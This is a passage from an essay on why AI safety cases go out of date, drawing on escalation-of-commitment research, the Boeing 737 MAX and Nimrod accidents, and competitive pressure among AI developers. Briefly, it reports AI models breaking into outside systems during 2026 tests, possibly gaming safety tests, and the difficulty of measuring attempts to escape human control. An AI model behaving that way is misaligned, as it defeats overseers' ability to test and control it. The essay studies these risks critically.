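|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | Research and development | Five years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 1 | Advertising | Five years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising | Five years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising | Five quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
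| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising | Five years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising | Five quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design | Five years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design | Five quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven comparisons, people put less money into their original choice after bad results than after good ones. The averages were 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. The two comparisons that supported Staw both used the shorter period, when people might reasonably think it too early to judge. Neither of those two differences was large enough to rule out chance.

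Escalation may also be weaker in familiar work. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, gave people from a single organisation a decision about selling expenses. They found no escalation, and suspected this was because the participants were so familiar with this kind of decision. Safety reviewers at an AI developer also know their material, although a new model can present them with a situation nobody has met before.

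The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for Staw's experiment in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The wider evidence on sunk cost is just as uneven. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found the usual effect when people answered questions about imaginary situations, but the reverse effect when the same people made actual choices in an experiment. Questionnaires may therefore not predict how organisations behave.

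### Whether continuing counts as doing something

The wording of a decision can also affect whether people continue a failing project. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, asked people to imagine managing a project to build a device that hides aircraft from radar. The project had spent half of its $10 million budget, and a competitor had just launched a better product. In one version, the project would end unless the manager acted to release more money, while in another it would continue unless the manager acted to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

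In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. Three further experiments with Americans recruited online found smaller differences in the same direction, about 9 to 11 points, though one of the three results was too uncertain to count for much by itself. Across all four experiments, the combined difference was 0.37 standard deviations, which is modest. Feldman and Wong attribute the difference to an urge to act after bad news, whatever the action is.

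The students in Staw's experiment had to allocate money, so they could support the failing division only by acting. A deployed AI system usually keeps running unless somebody intervenes. If the radar results also apply to AI systems, people who receive bad news about a deployed system should be more willing to stop it than Staw's experiment suggests. That would count against the first explanation when a system is already in use.

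But every participant in these experiments had to answer the question, whereas nobody at Calder has to ask it. The head of engineering can read the supplier's release notes, intend to think about them and never decide anything. A repair might also satisfy people's urge to act, so that they feel less need to reconsider the assessment. OpenAI's partial repair of its test environment in July is consistent with this, though the leaders involved also lacked important information.

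### Problem loans at Californian banks

The closest evidence from real organisations is about banks. A bank keeps a running estimate of how much of each loan the borrower will fail to repay. If the borrower gets into difficulty, the bank should set money aside for the expected loss, and if recovery looks hopeless it should write the loan off. Setting money aside is a different decision from lending more. The bank keeps the loan and revises its assessment of the risk, much as Calder could keep the agent and revise its safety case.

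Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed banks in California over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. The first explanation predicts this result, because managers who had approved the loans, or presided over their approval, would keep rating them too generously, while their successors would have no earlier decision to defend.

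This evidence is stronger than any questionnaire in that the managers were professionals making decisions with real consequences, but nobody chose at random which managers left. Managers can lose their jobs over bad loans, so the loans may cause the departures, although following banks over several years helps to establish which came first. A new manager also tends to review the books on arrival and may find problems that the old one had not noticed. New managers also have reasons to report losses early, because they can blame their predecessors and will look better when results improve. These incentives could produce the same pattern without any self-justification.

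A change of staff is a weaker test for telling the first explanation from the third if new staff may get credit for finding fault with earlier work. A new head of engineering at Calder, for example, could get credit for finding fault with January's safety case in her first month that she would not get a year later. A better comparison would be someone who takes over only the assessment and would get no credit for making a fresh start.

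New people do not always judge a project afresh, either. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contribute to escalation, but that escalation can occur without them. Olivola (2018) found that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. The 2022 study in FORRT's atlas tested whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation and found mixed results. A successor who respects the colleagues who wrote the safety case may defend it almost as readily as they would.

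### What carries over to a safety team

The finding about biased evaluation transfers best because it concerns how people judge information, which is what reviewers do, and doesn't depend on anyone handing out money. The bias also needs ambiguous evidence. Schultze and colleagues say that in the typical escalation situation, results are disappointing but not so bad that withdrawal is the obvious answer, and they cite experiments in which unambiguous signs of failure reduced escalation. A model's new test score is usually ambiguous in this way, because someone can always ask whether the exercises were realistic, the testers tried hard enough or the model recognised the test.

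This may help to explain why organisations stopped tests so fast in most of the 2026 cases. Once a company knows that its model has broken into a stranger's systems, it is hard to interpret the evidence in a reassuring way. Anthropic's same-day halt of tests it had approved does not fit a strong version of the first explanation, in which people defend their approvals whatever the evidence. Anthropic's first account of why the incidents happened is a more likely example of biased judgement, because the transcripts allowed a comforting reading and the company was slow to withdraw it. But Anthropic's own researchers designed the experiments that overturned this reading, and experiments take time, so the delay could reflect bias but doesn't prove it.

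Other parts of the research apply only by analogy. Nearly every escalation experiment begins with bad results, such as falling profits or a competitor's better product, whereas a safety assumption often fails when things are going well. Calder's new model writes better code than the old one, the company's engineers are pleased, and no incident has occurred. The head of engineering has no loss to recover, so prospect theory gives no reason to expect extra risk-taking, and she may feel no need to justify a decision that seems to have worked. The escalation research is therefore better evidence about what she would do after an incident than about what she would do in the months before it.

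Reviewers have also invested mostly effort, whereas most of the experiments involve money. Soman (2001) found that time already spent influences people less than money does, and *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) retested that result. The experiments also usually study one person making one decision, but several people sign a real safety case. Some of them have a professional interest in finding problems, and they remember how earlier decisions turned out. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past errors affect later escalation, and that the effect depends on whether the manager had persisted with a failing project or abandoned a promising one. A reviewer who once blocked a harmless model might therefore approach the next ambiguous result differently from a colleague who once approved a dangerous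 one.

An AI developer could easily test the central claim on its own staff. It would give the same ambiguous retest results to three groups of reviewers: people who had signed the original safety case, people who had read it at the time and agreed but not signed, and people who had never seen it. If only the signers discounted the results, self-justification would be the likely reason. If those who had only agreed discounted them just as much, the cause would be ordinary confidence in an earlier judgement, and taking the signers off the review would not be enough.

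## Second explanation: nobody notices that the assumption broke

The experiment proposed above would show every reviewer the same results, but in ordinary work nothing guarantees that everyone sees the same information. The person who sees a change often works in a different department or company from the people who maintain the safety case. If the news never reaches them, the safety case can stay wrong even when nobody is defending an earlier decision or gaining from the delay.

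For Calder's safety case to be updated after the supplier swaps the model in March, an engineer has to see the release notes, realise that the change could matter for safety, know that the safety case exists, and tell the team that maintains it. Somebody on that team then has to work out which claim the change affects. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening (an invented figure), all five happen with probability 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33. About two in three such changes would therefore leave the safety case as it was, even if everyone at Calder is honest and fairly diligent.

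### Four ways to miss a change

Sometimes nobody wrote the assumption down. Calder's team assumed that engineers would run one copy of the agent at a time, because in January everyone did. When an engineer starts running twenty copies at once, a reader who checks the safety case line by line will still find nothing false in it.

Sometimes the assumption is written down, but nobody checks whether it still holds. Calder's list includes the assumption that the agent's permissions stay fixed, but nobody is responsible for comparing the list with the agent's current permissions.

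A third possibility is that the person who sees the change doesn't know that an assessment depends on what was changed. For example, an infrastructure engineer who opens a route from the practice machines to a software server knows what she has changed, but if she has never heard of the safety case, she has no reason to tell anyone.

Finally, just as practical drift changes the work, people's idea of what is acceptable can change until small departures from the plan look normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers grew more willing to accept some damage, until a seal failed completely.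 On Vaughan's account, they were mostly following their organisation's rules.

Whether an alarm goes off can depend heavily on its baseline. Suppose Calder's agent attempts a forbidden command ten times in January, and the number grows by 30% a month. An alarm that goes off when the count rises by 50% from the previous month will never go off, although by July the count is 1.3^6 ≈ 4.8 times what it was in January. An alarm that compares each month with January instead will go off in March, when the count is up 69%. People do see the departures here, so this is the closest of the four to biased judgement. But they need not have approved anything, since an engineer who joins Calder in June, for example, will take June's count as normal.

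### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner designed in the 1960s, entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. However, the report's figures for the software come largely from Boeing's engineering documents.

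The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicates that the nose is pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. Boeing first designed it for a high-speed manoeuvre outside normal airline flying, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

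Boeing stopped updating the 737 MAX safety assessment at Revision C of the flight control software requirements, which contained only high-speed values, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The reviewers came from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from NASA and from nine other aviation authorities. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The assessment could have been entirely accurate about Revision C, but it didn't cover the version airlines were flying.

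The higher limit also made some of the assessment's reasoning harder to defend. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would travel about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. Under the original limit, a single activation would have ended after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could continue for about 9.3 seconds, so how far the stabiliser moved now depended on how quickly the pilot responded. The panel found no research supporting the four-second assumption and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting the problem.

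The assessment also allowed for how rarely the aircraft would fly in certain conditions. The rules capped the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure at one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance of being in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand (10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7). The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the official guidance behind this allowance was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating safety. Extending MCAS to low speeds was another reason to re-examine the allowance, because without the allowance the same failure rate would exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand.

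Boeing had recorded many of its assumptions in internal documents, separate from its database of design requirements. The panel found no obvious feedback loop for checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design developed. One assumption was that pilots of the MAX would already know the previous 737. Air Canada had never bought that model, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

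### Who heard about the stronger software

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA documents describing the increase in power (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the people who decide how much training airline pilots need did not. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA of the low-speed extension many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have told the FAA without the information reaching the staff whose work depended on it.

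Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. If he didn't, he and the official were both relying on a design that Boeing had abandoned a few hours earlier.

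The FAA also had few people to piece the information together. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 people certifying aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then delegated approval of both to Boeing in the last months before certification. In January 2017 the FAA rejected one analysis because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

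Several FAA certification engineers first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in a review that began in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Their detection delay was about two years and nine months, and it ended only because an aircraft had crashed. The delay was far shorter for the flight-test staff, so its length depends on whose knowledge is counted, as with the message board at OpenAI.

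These engineers are the best evidence for the second explanation. They hadn't approved the stronger version of MCAS, so they had no decision about it to defend, and they earned nothing from sales of the aircraft. They lacked the information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had been fully aware of the details, they would probably have required a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. It believes the analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgement with hindsight, but its FAA members had no obvious reason to exaggerate what their own agency had missed.

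### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

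The inquiry's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the loss to design flaws introduced in three stages over about two decades. The manufacturer fitted a duct carrying hot air between the engines in about 1969, the manufacturer's successor added another hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight followed in about 1989.

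The Nimrod also had a safety case, which ought to have found them. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew it up, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

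In Haddon-Cave's view, the work was undermined by a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his description of the work as a paperwork exercise. An engineer who already believes the aircraft is safe looks for papers that show it, instead of inspecting the aircraft to find out how fuel could reach a hot pipe, and treats a missing answer as a gap in the filing. The team assumed the conclusion that the safety case was supposed to test, so they never recorded it there as an assumption that could fail.

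Thirty years of flying is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Nimrod had carried its permanent refuelling equipment only since about 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the relevant record was about twelve years long. A fleet that averaged one catastrophic fire every ten years would have about a 5% chance of getting through thirty years without one (e^-3), so a spotless record of that length would be reasonable evidence that the risk was lower. The same fleet would have about a 30% chance of getting through twelve years (e^-1.2). The aircraft were also getting older, and the military was using them more heavily. A summary published by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, lists both changes. It also describes the failure to react to warning signs in the 1970s and 1980s as normalisation of deviance, so the years that reassured people included incidents that should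 have worried them.

The Nimrod's safety case was already wrong when the team finished it in March 2005, whereas the 737 MAX's assessment was sound until the aircraft changed. The Nimrod's detection delay therefore ran from March 2005 until the fire, about eighteen months. Updating the document would not have helped, because each update would have started from the same mistaken belief.

### Safety cases that nobody uses

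The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example of a common complaint. Haddon-Cave also criticised a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases, and the first fault on his list was bureaucratic length. Lord Cullen, a judge who led several British accident inquiries, had insisted that safety cases were meant as an aid to thinking about risk, not as an end in themselves (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion "paper safety". Such cases are no use even when new, unlike shelf-ware, which may have been sound when it was finished.

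Feakins and colleagues argue that research on safety cases for frontier AI risks repeating these mistakes. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI research concentrates on whether to deploy a finished model, and the researchers argue that the model is safe because testers found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because of decisions made throughout their design. Surviving a bird strike in a test is only one part of the argument for an engine's safety. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, which doesn't work if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

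Feakins and colleagues' criticism is partly that published research covers too little of what happens between a model's deployment and its retirement, whereas safety evaluation continues after release in every safety-critical industry. They concede that several AI papers mention monitoring after deployment, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. Some proposals go further, since both Buhl and colleagues' sketch and the fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed set deadlines for revision. Feakins and colleagues also reviewed published research, which is limited evidence about what AI developers do in practice.

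Their other complaint, that researchers treat development and deployment separately, fits the 737 MAX better. The decisive change to MCAS came a year before certification, so monitoring only aircraft in service would have started too late to catch it. AI developers face the same problem when they keep training a model or add tools to it between the safety tests and the release.

*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) starts from the premise that some assumptions made during design will fail in operation. It proposes recording the conditions under which each assumption about human behaviour holds, then watching for signs that it needs revising. That would address assumptions like Boeing's four-second one, if somebody wrote them down and the signs reached a person who could act on them.

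### Warnings that did arrive

Poor communication cannot explain a delay that continues after the right people have the news, and both aircraft had such delays. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave's inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call". The people writing the safety case may never have heard about the rupture, in which case they lacked information. But if they had heard, they kept believing the aircraft was safe even though they had been hired to find this kind of hazard. Ordinary confidence in an old aircraft seems a more likely reason than self-justification, since few of them can have worked on the 1969 design, although BAE Systems was the successor to the firms that introduced the flaws.

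At Boeing, several people asked the right questions, according to emails obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot reported that MCAS had worked against his attempts to trim the aircraft. A second engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. This later happened in both crashes. Participants in a meeting on June 22 decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

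The assessment was outdated partly because Boeing decided not to revise it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that Boeing considered whether the low-speed extension required a revision and concluded that it did not, because high speed was the critical case. Someone had therefore connected the change with the assessment, and better communication inside Boeing would only have brought the same question to the same people. An outsider might have answered it differently, so it mattered a great deal that the FAA's engineers never got to ask it.

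A lack of information is an even weaker explanation for the months after the first crash. Within nine days the FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots. Boeing and the FAA also agreed that the software needed changing, but they judged that the risk to aircraft in service did not justify further action in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A draft of the FAA's internal review of MCAS implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first. By then, even engineers with no earlier decisions to defend had all the relevant information.

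Some of the gaps in communication were not accidents either. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, they were concerned that presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. No senior managers attended, and Boeing points out that it did tell regulators about MCAS by name, sometimes calling it new. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. But the employees at that meeting understood that a clearer description would cost the company time and money, and this may be part of the reason the FAA's engineers knew too little about MCAS.

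## Third explanation: continuing pays

The Boeing employees who chose a less alarming way to describe MCAS were concerned about cost. They had the information they needed, and nothing suggests that they were defending an earlier mistake.

The third explanation is that people leave an assessment alone because they or their employer would lose more than they gained by changing it. People who accept this disagree about who benefits. Some think that managers and companies gain from continuing while owners, customers or the public bear the risk. Others think that continuing after bad news is often right for everyone, and that escalation researchers have been too quick to call it a mistake.

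### Managers who know more than their board

Economists call the first situation an agency problem. A board hires a manager to act on its behalf, but she knows more about the project than the board does and has her own career to think about. Suppose Calder's head of engineering learns in June that the new model has invalidated January's safety case. Admitting it would damage her standing by an amount she values at $20,000. If she keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the agent does serious damage and the truth comes out, in which case she would lose $200,000. Her expected loss from keeping quiet is therefore $10,000, half of what she would lose by admitting the problem. Calder would lose $5 million in the same event, an expected loss of $250,000, and would much rather pay for a new safety case. She knows the assessment is wrong and keeps quiet because she expects to lose less that way, whereas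 someone who was justifying herself would believe the reassuring story.

Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions*, argued that a manager who has private information and can benefit at the owner's expense can be acting rationally when she continues a failing project, even if it looks irrational to the owner. Their experiment supported this, and *The Impact of Adverse Selection and Risk Propensity* (2012), a partial replication with 146 people, had consistent results. In another experiment, *Managers' Adverse Selection in Resource Allocation* (2003), people became less inclined to continue losing projects under a different pay scheme. That supports the agency argument, since a need to feel competent shouldn't depend much on how people are paid. But the experimenters supplied both the private information and the incentive to exploit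 it, so these studies don't show how often real managers have both.

Concern for reputation alone may be enough to make people continue. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole analysed a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates what she knows, but eventually she becomes unwilling to change her investments when new information arrives. Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, modelled a manager who privately learns how a project is going and delays quitting, as a banker might keep renewing a bad loan. Banks learn mostly from bad news, such as a default, and in such cases the distortion tends to grow with the expected quality of the project. AI developers also learn more from an incident than from a quiet month. If the result carries over to them, they would be slowest to withdraw the assessments they had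 thought best.

Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Chulkov's *Economic studies in project escalation and project selection* found that firms were significantly more likely to discontinue operations after turnover among their top executives. It attributes escalation to managers who conceal mistakes to protect their reputations. But as with the Californian banks, a successor would behave the same way whether the old manager had been hiding a mistake or sincerely defending it.

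### How bad news travels, and whom people trust

Hirshleifer's review of these incentives describes how managers try to bring good news forward and delay bad news. They can do so without lying. Suppose an engineer at Calder reports that the retest score of twelve is over the limit of ten. Her team lead writes that the score was slightly high and that some exercises may have been faulty. The head of engineering tells the board that the team has finished its retest and there have been no incidents. All three statements are accurate, but the board doesn't know that the agent failed. Outsiders may hear even less. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower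 protections*.

People who stay the course may also win more trust than people who change their minds. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, 429 Americans read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence for completing the product than for cutting the company's losses. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, 602 people could send part of a small bonus to someone who had supposedly faced the same choice. They sent an average of 60% to those who had persisted and 47% to those who had quit.

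In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves and then decided how much of any money they received to return. Those who persisted returned 35% on average and those who quit returned 31%, so the extra trust was partly deserved. If people persisted in order to win trust, they should have done so more often when others could see their choice, but being observed made no detectable difference. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. That is plausible, but it is closer to the first explanation than to the agency argument, in which managers persist out of calculation.

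Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who persisted with a project as more competent, warm and confident, but only if those people had already invested in it. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Observers therefore seem to reward consistency. A safety reviewer who withdraws her approval is inconsistent in this sense, but observers might judge her more kindly than an executive who abandons a product, because she is trying to protect people from harm.

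### Competition between AI developers

Even a fully informed board might prefer to continue if stopping would let a rival take the market. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing the whole industry, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

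Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers doubt their safety cases, and each can pause to review or continue. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each developer gets one more point by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and end up with 1 instead of 3.

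An honest revision of a safety case may oblige a developer to stop work, so a developer that would lose too much by stopping has a reason to avoid the revision.

Developers can still slow down alone despite competition. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the year's incidents. Those incidents had also made continuing less attractive, so the slowdowns don't show that either company would have acted on a private doubt. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to go first with less sacrifice. A developer would pause, move its staff to safety research and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. Irving doubts that companies would more readily agree to pause only under certain conditions, as some people think, because they would have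 to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do.

Irving was replying to Alexander (2026), who in *Against SURA* defends continuing on grounds other than profit. If the developers who care most about safety stop alone, they lose a lead of perhaps several months that they could have used to make very advanced systems safe. On this view, the public also gains when they continue. But a company continuing for profit could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

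### Westover's objection to safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) applies the argument about incentives to safety cases. It criticises a popular proposal that would require developers to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if they fail. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under great pressure to let AI progress continue. Dangerous models will probably pass, and their developers will carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

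The argument requires both that the evidence is unclear and that auditors face commercial pressure. If the evidence were clear, the pressure would have less influence on the verdict, and without the pressure, auditors could refuse approval whenever they were in doubt. Cotra supports the first premise, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to game the tests that companies report. Axios supports the second, reporting that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI.

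Westover also points out that such a rule would discourage developers from running tests in which a model might behave badly, including cybersecurity tests. Both detection delay and revision delay would then grow, because a company can't be required to act on a result it doesn't have.

Westover's conclusion is a forecast, and one event in 2026 seems to count against it. In August, OpenAI took only days to conclude that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, even though that conclusion was inconvenient. But OpenAI's conclusion was about the model's capabilities. Westover doubts the next step, in which a developer argues that a capable model is safe anyway, because the tests supporting that argument are much weaker. Westover doesn't reject risk assessment, but the proposed alternative includes limits that don't depend on anyone's safety case, such as a ban on using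 models less than six months old for AI research. If Westover is right, updating safety cases more often won't be enough, because people under pressure can revise a document every month and reach the same conclusion each time.

### Feedback that could mean anything

Ambiguous evidence makes it easier for self-interested people to continue, but it can also be a fair reason to continue. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, suspected that the projects in escalation research had not truly failed. Bowen gave 208 students an investment task, varying how ambiguous the results were and whether the students had a standard for judging them. Students who saw the results as clearly bad stopped investing, while those who found them ambiguous invested more. Students who had a standard reinvested less when results fell below it.

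*The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* describes a later test of the idea. People repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some got clear early results and others got ambiguous ones, and then everyone's results turned bad. Only those who had started with ambiguous results increased their spending, and they increased it less if they had a standard for judging results. A safety team that has explained away noisy test scores for months might likewise be slow to react when the scores become clearly worse.

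Bowen argues that nobody can call a decision an error without a criterion for failure set beforehand. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues applied this to EXPO 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that Staw and a colleague had used as a typical case of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss passed $300 million. But the provincial premier told Radzicki and colleagues that he had wanted to attract tourists, trade and international attention and to develop the site. By those goals, an operating loss didn't mean the fair had failed. The premier had an obvious reason to describe his goals broadly once the losses were known. Neither he nor his critics could prove their case without a target written down at the start, which is a good reason to write one.

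### Waiting and overreacting

Continuing can also be worthwhile because it provides information. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of working and would be worth $60 million if it did. A first trial costs $3 million and reveals whether the drug works, and finishing development costs another $20 million. Committing the full $23 million today loses $11 million on average (0.2 × 60 − 23). Paying only for the trial, and continuing only if it succeeds, gains $5 million on average (0.2 × (60 − 20) − 3). A company that looked only at the full budget would give up too early. Economists call the difference between these two averages option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

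Option value can also favour stopping. Calder can switch off its agent during a retest and switch it back on next week, but if it leaves the agent running and the agent deletes the payment records, nobody can undo that. Waiting justifies keeping a risky system running only if useful information is on its way and the harm in the meantime would be small or reversible.

Sticking with an earlier choice also has some value. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarises research by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, who argue that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that staying with the one they chose keeps their decisions consistent. The article's examples include Apple's Lisa computer, a commercial failure whose design ideas went into the Macintosh, but such examples are easy to pick in hindsight.

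Reacting to every change would also waste effort, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose Calder's agent has a 6% chance of solving each of the fifty exercises, which gives an average score of three. Even if the agent never changes, it will score five or more in about 18% of retests. An engineer who reopened the safety case each time would soon stop taking high scores seriously. In an interview published by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, the psychologist Donald Hantula recommends a rule from manufacturing, under which a result counts as a problem only when it is about three standard deviations or more from the average. For Calder, that means a score of nine or more, which an unchanged agent would reach only about 0.3% of the time.

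However, the manufacturing rule would miss most real changes at Calder. An agent that had become twice as good, with a 12% chance on each exercise, would reach the threshold of nine only 14% of the time. A threshold of five would catch it 73% of the time, but would also produce false alarms. The right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed change.

### Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol

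Drug developers faced a long series of such decisions over high-density lipoprotein (HDL), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, whereas low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol helps to cause them. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. In 1990 researchers in Japan described people with no working CETP, who had much more HDL cholesterol than usual and somewhat less LDL cholesterol. Companies then developed drugs to block CETP, assuming that raising HDL would prevent heart disease. They saw the fall in LDL as an added benefit, according to the review *Obicetrapib*.

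*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) describes the four drugs that reached large trials. The trials defined a major event slightly differently, but all counted heart attacks and deaths from heart disease.

| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL or other non-HDL cholesterol | Major events, drug against placebo |
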